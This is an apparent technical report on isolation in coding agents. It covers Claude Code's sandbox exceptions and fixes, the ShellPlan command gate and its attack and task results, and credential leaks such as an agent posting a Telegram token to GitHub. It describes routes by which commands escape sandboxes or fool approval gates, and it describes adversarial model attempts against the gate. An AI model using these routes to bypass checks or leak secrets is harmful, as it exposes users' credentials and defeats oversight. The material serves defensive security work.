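- Hooks that Claude Code runs have the user's full access. So do local tool servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol.
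- Mods, a kind of plugin, run their own code inside Claude Code.
- Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox run with full access.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside.
- Commands that the user types at Claude Code's own prompt usually run outside as well.

Removing or masking a variable in the sandbox settings does not affect any of these. A separate setting strips credentials from every program that Claude Code starts, including hooks.

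Exclusions can easily cover the commands that most need limits. On macOS, `gh` may fail in the sandbox because it can't verify encrypted connections, and Anthropic suggests excluding it. `gh`, which can post to GitHub, would then run with the user's stored login and no limit on files or hosts. However, Claude Code keeps a call in the sandbox if it contains a command substitution, even if the program is excluded. That should include accidental substitutions, though `gh` might then fail and the agent might ask to run the same command outside the sandbox.

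Claude Code has a flaw similar to the one in Codex's allow rules. If the user has an allow rule for a command, the rule also approves a retry outside the sandbox, without a prompt. Claude Code tries the command in the sandbox first, whereas Codex skips the sandbox for a command that matches a rule. A user can forbid these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, or add a rule that requires a prompt for each one.

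Codex's profiles have similar gaps. They don't cover tool servers, connected apps, browser control or commands the user approved to run with more access.

A developer can close most of these gaps by putting the whole session in one sandbox. According to Anthropic, the package behind Claude Code's sandbox can wrap the entire program, and a container can do the same job. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) treats instructions, permission rules, the command sandbox and this outer isolation as four separate layers, of which only the instructions are advisory. But the outer layer protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without using its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login.

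### Which sandboxed commands run without a prompt

Claude Code lets the user decide whether the sandbox replaces approval prompts. In regular permissions mode, a sandboxed command goes through the same checks as any other. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, including commands that edit files it would ask before changing with its own editing tool.

Some commands still get the usual checks. Deny rules apply, as do rules that require a prompt for a particular command, such as `git push`. Claude Code also checks attempts to delete critical folders. It checks commands that begin with a variable assignment too, because the variable can change which program runs, as in Cursor and OpenClaw. In Claude Code, such a command stays in the sandbox even if the user approves it, so a changed variable can do less damage.

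TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. The figure doesn't measure safety, and Anthropic's employees may do different work from other users. But fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, and the remaining ones tend to concern new hosts and commands that leave the sandbox.

Auto-allow mode removes human review from everything inside the sandbox. A command can delete uncommitted work in the project, or read a key that nobody listed as withheld, without anyone seeing the command first, so it makes sense to list the credentials before turning this mode on.

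### Defaults in other agents

Isolation varies greatly among other agents. Barbaste and colleagues compared the safety controls of eleven systems in their July 2026 versions. Codex had the most elaborate controls, combining command rules, a model that reviews approvals, and sandboxes for three operating systems. Mini-SWE-agent had the fewest, with limits on a session's cost and number of steps. These limits stop an agent stuck in a loop, but they don't restrict what a command can read or send.

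Mini-SWE-agent's developers report that it scores in the same range on a standard programming benchmark as systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the systems used different models. Still, it suggests that developers can't judge an agent's isolation by its benchmark score, because a sandbox does little to help an agent finish its task.

Claude Code's sandbox has more features than most, but by default Claude Code leaves isolation to the user, as OpenClaw, Aider and the Gemini CLI of 2025 did.

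Anthropic has some reason to leave Claude Code's sandbox off by default. The sandbox breaks Docker, many database clients and some browser tests, and new users who meet those failures might turn it off for good. The opposite default is workable in Codex, but its users face similar failures and can get past them by approving commands to run outside the sandbox.

### Repairs to Claude Code's sandbox

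According to Anthropic's documentation, before version 2.1.285 a project's settings could override a user's ban on retrying commands outside the sandbox. They could also route commands through a different proxy, which Claude Code's lists of allowed hosts don't control. A downloaded project therefore had some control over the sandbox meant to contain it. Since that version, project settings can't override the user's ban, and Claude Code ignores a project's proxy setting when an administrator has required the sandbox or when certain network locks apply.

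Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to any address an allowed hostname resolved to, including local addresses. After each command, the sandbox removes certain new files that could make Git treat the project folder as a different kind of repository. Before version 2.1.315, this cleanup could delete a user's folder and its contents.

The documentation describes these as changes in behaviour, not vulnerabilities, and doesn't rate their severity. Soldani checked the handbook against version 2.1.322 on 12 November 2026, so anyone who has updated since then has all of these fixes.

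### GitHub as an approved destination

An agent that opens pull requests needs access to GitHub, which serves a company's private code and a stranger's public page from the same host. By default, Claude Code's proxy can read the hostname but not the encrypted request, so it can't distinguish between the two.

Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` can let data leave the sandbox. It adds that a command might give the proxy an allowed domain name but connect to a different server, since the proxy relies on the name the command supplies. OpenAI notes that Codex's domain rules don't establish whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

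With TLS termination on, Claude Code's proxy can read the contents of requests, but it uses them only to replace placeholders, not to filter requests. A company can substitute its own proxy, which could let an agent read from GitHub but refuse requests that create a repository. Claude Code's host lists don't apply to traffic that goes through the company's proxy, so the company has to write all the rules for that traffic itself, which is a lot of work for a small team.

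Withholding credentials is more useful here than limiting network access. It would have kept the Telegram token out of the OpenClaw agent's GitHub issue, while a sandbox that allowed access to GitHub would have let the token through. But no credential setting would have kept the screenshots from leaking, because the images themselves were confidential.

A developer can also keep GitHub off the list of allowed hosts and give the agent a separate tool that posts to one repository. The tool holds the GitHub login, and shell commands don't have the login and can't reach the site. A local tool server runs outside Claude Code's sandbox, so the tool itself has to restrict access to that repository, preferably with a token that is valid only there.

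## ShellPlan, a gate that runs only the command it has checked

A sandbox limits the damage when an approval gate makes an error on a command. ShellPlan, the gate that Li proposes in *ParseGap*, removes one cause of such errors by never giving the approved text to a shell. It parses the command once into a structured plan, checks the plan and starts the programs itself. Anything it can't parse or doesn't allow goes to the user. ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 harmful commands in Li's tests, but it also fails to approve a fair amount of ordinary shell code and does very little to protect secrets.

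### Removing the second reader

The eight gates that Li tested all check a command and then let a shell read the same text again. Checking the text more carefully doesn't help much if the fault arises in the later reading. Li and colleagues, who built QuoteBench, ran a standard error checker for shell scripts on commands that failed only when a second shell read them. It flagged only 34.6% of them, because each command was well formed on its own.

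Commands also change in everyday use before they reach their programs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls from real coding sessions on Windows. Among calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0%. They argue that adding quotes or escapes only moves the problem to the next parser, whereas text sent through a channel that is not parsed, such as an argument list, arrives unchanged. Their repair tool, INTACT, uses such a channel when possible and otherwise rejects the call. But INTACT only ensures that the command arrives as the model wrote it, even if the command is harmful. ShellPlan uses the same principle to decide which commands may run.

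### One pipeline, from text to running programs

Take an invented command that shows the five most frequent lines in a project's log files:

```
sort *.log | uniq -c | sort -rn | head -n 5
```

ShellPlan first compiles this into a plan of four commands joined by pipes. Each command in a plan has a program name, arguments, and any variable assignments or redirections. The program name must appear literally in the text, so ShellPlan rejects a name that comes from a variable. The supported Bash features include pipes, chains of commands, variables, filename patterns, and `$(...)`, whose contents become a smaller plan inside the larger one. Unsupported features include lists in curly braces, `~` as shorthand for the home directory, and `cd`. If a line contains an unsupported feature, none of it runs.

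Next, ShellPlan checks the plan. Li's read-only policy lists all four programs, and each has a specification of the options and number of filenames it may take. For `sort`, the specification excludes the option that saves the result to a file. The checker must also parse `-rn` as two options, because `sort` does.

ShellPlan then replaces `*.log` with the names of the matching files and checks the finished arguments again. The first check couldn't cover these names, and anyone who can add a file to the project can choose its name. If a name begins with a hyphen, `sort` may treat it as an option. OpenClaw lacked this second check until version 2026.2.14. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28463*, its gate checked the arguments before a real shell expanded them, so an approved program could read files that the gate had not checked. OpenClaw now switches expansion off for a short list of text filters.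 This is simpler than checking again and is safe, but patterns like `*.log` no longer work with those filters.

Finally, ShellPlan locates the four programs and confirms that they are outside the project, so a project can't substitute its own version of `sort`. It starts them with `execve`, the system call that gives a program its finished argument list, and connects the pipes itself, so no shell is involved.

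### Why each program needs its own rules

Exact parsing shows which programs will start and what arguments they will receive, but not what the programs will do with those arguments. An earlier prototype of ShellPlan, which had no specifications for individual programs, allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases. That was better than six of the eight vendors' gates but worse than Mistral Vibe and Continue.

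Many harnesses have much looser rules. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that approves a line if the first word of every command in it is on a list. This rule treats `sort` the same whether it prints its result or overwrites a file. A model examines only the commands that aren't on the list, and the paper acknowledges that this check can miss attacks and adds a delay.

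ShellPlan has specifications for 20 programs, each listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. Variables set on the command line may affect only language, time zone and display. Git needs an extra check because a project's own Git settings can make Git start other programs. Before running any Git command, ShellPlan reads the settings of the project and of every repository nested inside it, and it continues only if every setting is on a permitted list.

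The accuracy of these specifications depends on Li's knowledge of the programs. Li tested 1,213 options to see whether each program treats the following word as the option's value, as specified. The tests found nine errors in the first version of the specifications and none in the final one. In 765 runs with permitted Git settings, Git never started an unexpected program. The results apply to the installed versions of the programs, and a later release that changed what a permitted option does would need a new specification.

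### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The first is about what gets executed. If ShellPlan can't compile a line, or the policy rejects the plan, it starts none of the line's programs and opens none of the files the line redirects to or from. If the policy accepts the plan, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a command that has passed all its checks or one of a few fixed, read-only probes that the checks require. No part of the text reaches a shell. A plan inside `$(...)` is always smaller than the plan around it, so the proof can apply the same argument at each level of nesting.

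This theorem doesn't cover what the programs do after they start. If the policy allows a project's test program, that program may well start its own shell.

The second theorem limits the effects of an accepted plan in which every program has a specification. Every resulting process is a checked command, a probe or a helper chosen by trusted settings. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only files that can change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, and the index Git uses to track a project's files. Under the read-only policy, output can go only to `/dev/null`, which discards it.

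The second theorem depends on two assumptions:

1. Inherited environment variables, settings outside the project and programs outside the project are trustworthy. The attacker controls only the files in the project and the text that the agent reads.
2. Each program behaves as its specification describes. With permitted arguments it writes no other files, starts no programs except those that trusted settings select, and reads its options as ShellPlan expects.

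The first assumption would be unsafe in a harness like OpenClaw's early 2026 versions, where a request could include its own environment variables. ShellPlan would presumably treat these variables as part of the trusted environment, so the harness would have to filter them first.

### Results against attacks and on ordinary tasks

ShellPlan stopped the 4,174 harmful commands, as well as all 207 harmful commands from further rounds in which several models tried to defeat it. It declined 12 of 161 harmless commands (7.5%) and approved none of the 316 commands that do more than read. Five vendors' gates declined fewer harmless commands, but each approved at least 12 of the 316.

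Li also compared gates on complete tasks. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones under four conditions, for a total of 760 runs. The three gates permitted the same 15 inspection programs and had the same prohibitions. No one was available to approve commands, so any command that needed the user's approval failed, and the agent could try something else.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Standard development tasks completed (of 60) | Special-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | All harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
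|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | 0 |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 45 | 39 | 84 | 2.1 ms |
| Model as judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6.1 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

Most of the drop from 93 to 74 comes from the special-syntax tasks, whose prompts deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the agent had to notice the refusal and find another way. Six frontier models did this well, completing all 36 of their standard tasks and 56 of their 60 harmless tasks overall. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 harmless tasks, down from 33. A developer who uses a strong model would therefore lose little, at least on tasks like these.

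Zero successes in 90 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. A second test makes a rate that high less likely, because no disguised attacks succeeded against ShellPlan in 250 runs. By comparison, 146 succeeded without a gate, 138 with Roo Code's gate, 129 with Cline's and 39 with OpenCode's.

Roo Code is a weak baseline because its gate did worst on Li's adversarial commands, so the comparison with the model judge is more interesting.

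### ShellPlan or a model as judge

The judge in Li's test was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, running on a remote server. It let six attacks through but completed 13 more harmless tasks than ShellPlan. Nearly all of that advantage came from the special-syntax tasks, because a model can read any Bash feature. Six seconds per task is tolerable for most work, and a stronger judge might have caught more attacks, so these figures don't settle how model judges in general compare with ShellPlan.

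*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), which describes a rule-based gate for supercomputers, gives two other reasons to prefer rules. An auditor can work out afterwards why the gate allowed each command, and the persuasion an attacker used on the agent won't work on the gate. ShellPlan shares these strengths, but it has no information about the user's request, so it can't approve an unusual command on the grounds that the task plainly requires it.

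A harness could let ShellPlan approve what it can check and have a model review the rest before interrupting the user. OpenClaw's automatic mode does something similar when a text filter has an option that OpenClaw's rules don't recognise.

In Li's benchmark a refused command never ran, whereas in ordinary use the user might approve it. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands. The average player missed a third of the threats. Players were short of time and about a third of the commands were threats, so the game is a poor guide to daily work. But any gate that leaves hard cases for a tired user to decide will do worse than ShellPlan's result of zero suggests.

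### Commands from real projects

Li also tested ShellPlan by replaying the same 60 records of real work used for the vendors' gates, following a protocol fixed in advance. Of these, 48 came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and 12 from sessions with OpenHands. ShellPlan approved 343 of the 456 read-only steps in the SWE-bench records (75%), slightly more than Codex's checker did. In the OpenHands records, ShellPlan approved none of the 108 read-only steps, because OpenHands began every command with `cd`.

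Two commands, `cd` and the line-numbering program `nl`, caused 198 of the 221 refusals. Li could fix the first by tracking the current directory and the second by writing a specification for `nl`, so the poor result with OpenHands reflects a gap in the present version rather than a fundamental weakness of the design.

Of the 348 approved commands, five refreshed Git's index, which the second assumption allows, and the others changed no files. Their output matched Bash's exactly in every comparison. When Li also allowed `pytest`, a program that runs a project's tests, 44 of 398 approved commands wrote files, and all 44 were `pytest` runs. The second theorem excludes such programs, although running tests is a large part of coding agents' work.

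ShellPlan is also very strict about changes to a project. In one test, it allowed only two of 20 ordinary changes even when writing to the project was permitted, and four under a broader policy. For now, an agent that runs its commands through ShellPlan would need a separate tool for editing files.

Li also installed ShellPlan in an unmodified copy of Codex CLI by disabling Codex's own shell and supplying ShellPlan as an external tool. Five attacks that had succeeded against the standard configuration all failed. This suggests that a vendor could adopt the design without rebuilding its agent. But ShellPlan couldn't control the Git command that Codex itself runs at start-up, so Li had to change the surrounding configuration to contain that flaw.

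### Remaining mismatches

ShellPlan replaces the shell, so it must reproduce the shell's behaviour, and Li found three cases where the final version still does not. One appeared in a test on 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a public collection of Bash commands. ShellPlan approved 434, and one of these gave the wrong output because a command inside `$(...)` received nothing when it should have read text from the surrounding pipeline. This refuted Li's prediction that there would be no mismatches. In the second, trivial mismatch, ShellPlan prints one slash instead of two at the start of certain directory names.

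The third concerns security. When the policy allows writing, ShellPlan can fail to recognise an unusual form of Git folder that someone has prepared in advance, and may let a command change the folder's settings. Those settings could make a later Git command run a program. In 52 follow-up tests, Bash ran such programs 20 times and ShellPlan never did, so the main danger is that someone later uses the folder outside ShellPlan.

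Earlier versions had more serious faults. Li's first detailed audit found 15 root causes, eight of which affected security, and the second found 18, including six that affected security. The design was already in place, so these were implementation mistakes. In a later stress test, another process kept swapping a folder for a link while ShellPlan tried to write to it. ShellPlan never wrote outside the project in 1,000 rounds, but 741 rounds ended in unhandled errors. Those crashes are safer than writing to the wrong place, but they would frustrate anyone who relied on ShellPlan for daily work.

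Li designed ShellPlan and chose most of the attacks, so Li could fix any flaws those attacks exposed. The outside records are a useful check because they come from other people's agents, but those agents were doing ordinary work, so the records provide little evidence of how well ShellPlan would resist a determined attacker.

### Secrets and the OpenClaw command

Li did not test secrecy, so these results don't show that ShellPlan keeps a key private. To behave as Bash does, ShellPlan passes on the environment variables it inherits, and the read-only policy permits `printenv`, which prints them. The policy also permits `jq`, a data-processing program that OpenClaw does not treat as a safe filter because it can read the environment. ShellPlan could therefore let an agent print a developer's keys. The policy permits no program for posting on the web, so publishing the keys would require another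 tool or a broader policy.

A harness can prevent this by withholding credentials before ShellPlan starts. Li did so in the Codex installation, where each command ran with a cleaned environment under an account with few rights, but outside Codex's sandbox. ShellPlan's design doesn't require turning the sandbox off, so a developer should keep one around it as well.

Li didn't test ShellPlan on the command that leaked OpenClaw's variables in March, so what follows is inference. Under the read-only policy, ShellPlan would have refused the command because the posting program isn't on the list. Even if the developer had allowed that program, ShellPlan would almost certainly still have refused, because `set` is built into the shell and ShellPlan supports very few such commands. It may also have refused because of the backticks, since Li describes support only for the newer `$(...)` form. After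 a refusal, the tokens would have stayed private unless the user approved the command and the harness passed it to Bash.

That outcome depends partly on which word the model put in backticks. If the word had been `printenv` and the policy allowed both programs, ShellPlan would have run `printenv` and posted the result, just as Bash would, provided that ShellPlan accepts backticks. ShellPlan ensures that the gate and the running program use the same interpretation of a Bash command, but it can't detect when the model only wanted to format a word.

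A structured request with a separate field for the text avoids this ambiguity, so GoPlus's advice to use API calls, reported by Coinlive, still suits this case better. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that can accept such requests. Li calls this gate the closest design to ShellPlan. If the agent sends an ordinary command line instead, the gate refers pipelines and substitutions for review. In a test with 65 commands, 25 had harmful effects without the gate and none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless commands.

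But Jing's gate can't check effects outside the file system, so it wouldn't detect a secret in a GitHub post either. It also requires agents to send structured requests instead of shell commands, whereas ShellPlan works with many of the commands they already write. An agent could sensibly use ShellPlan to search and read a project, and a separate tool with plain text fields for anything it posts.
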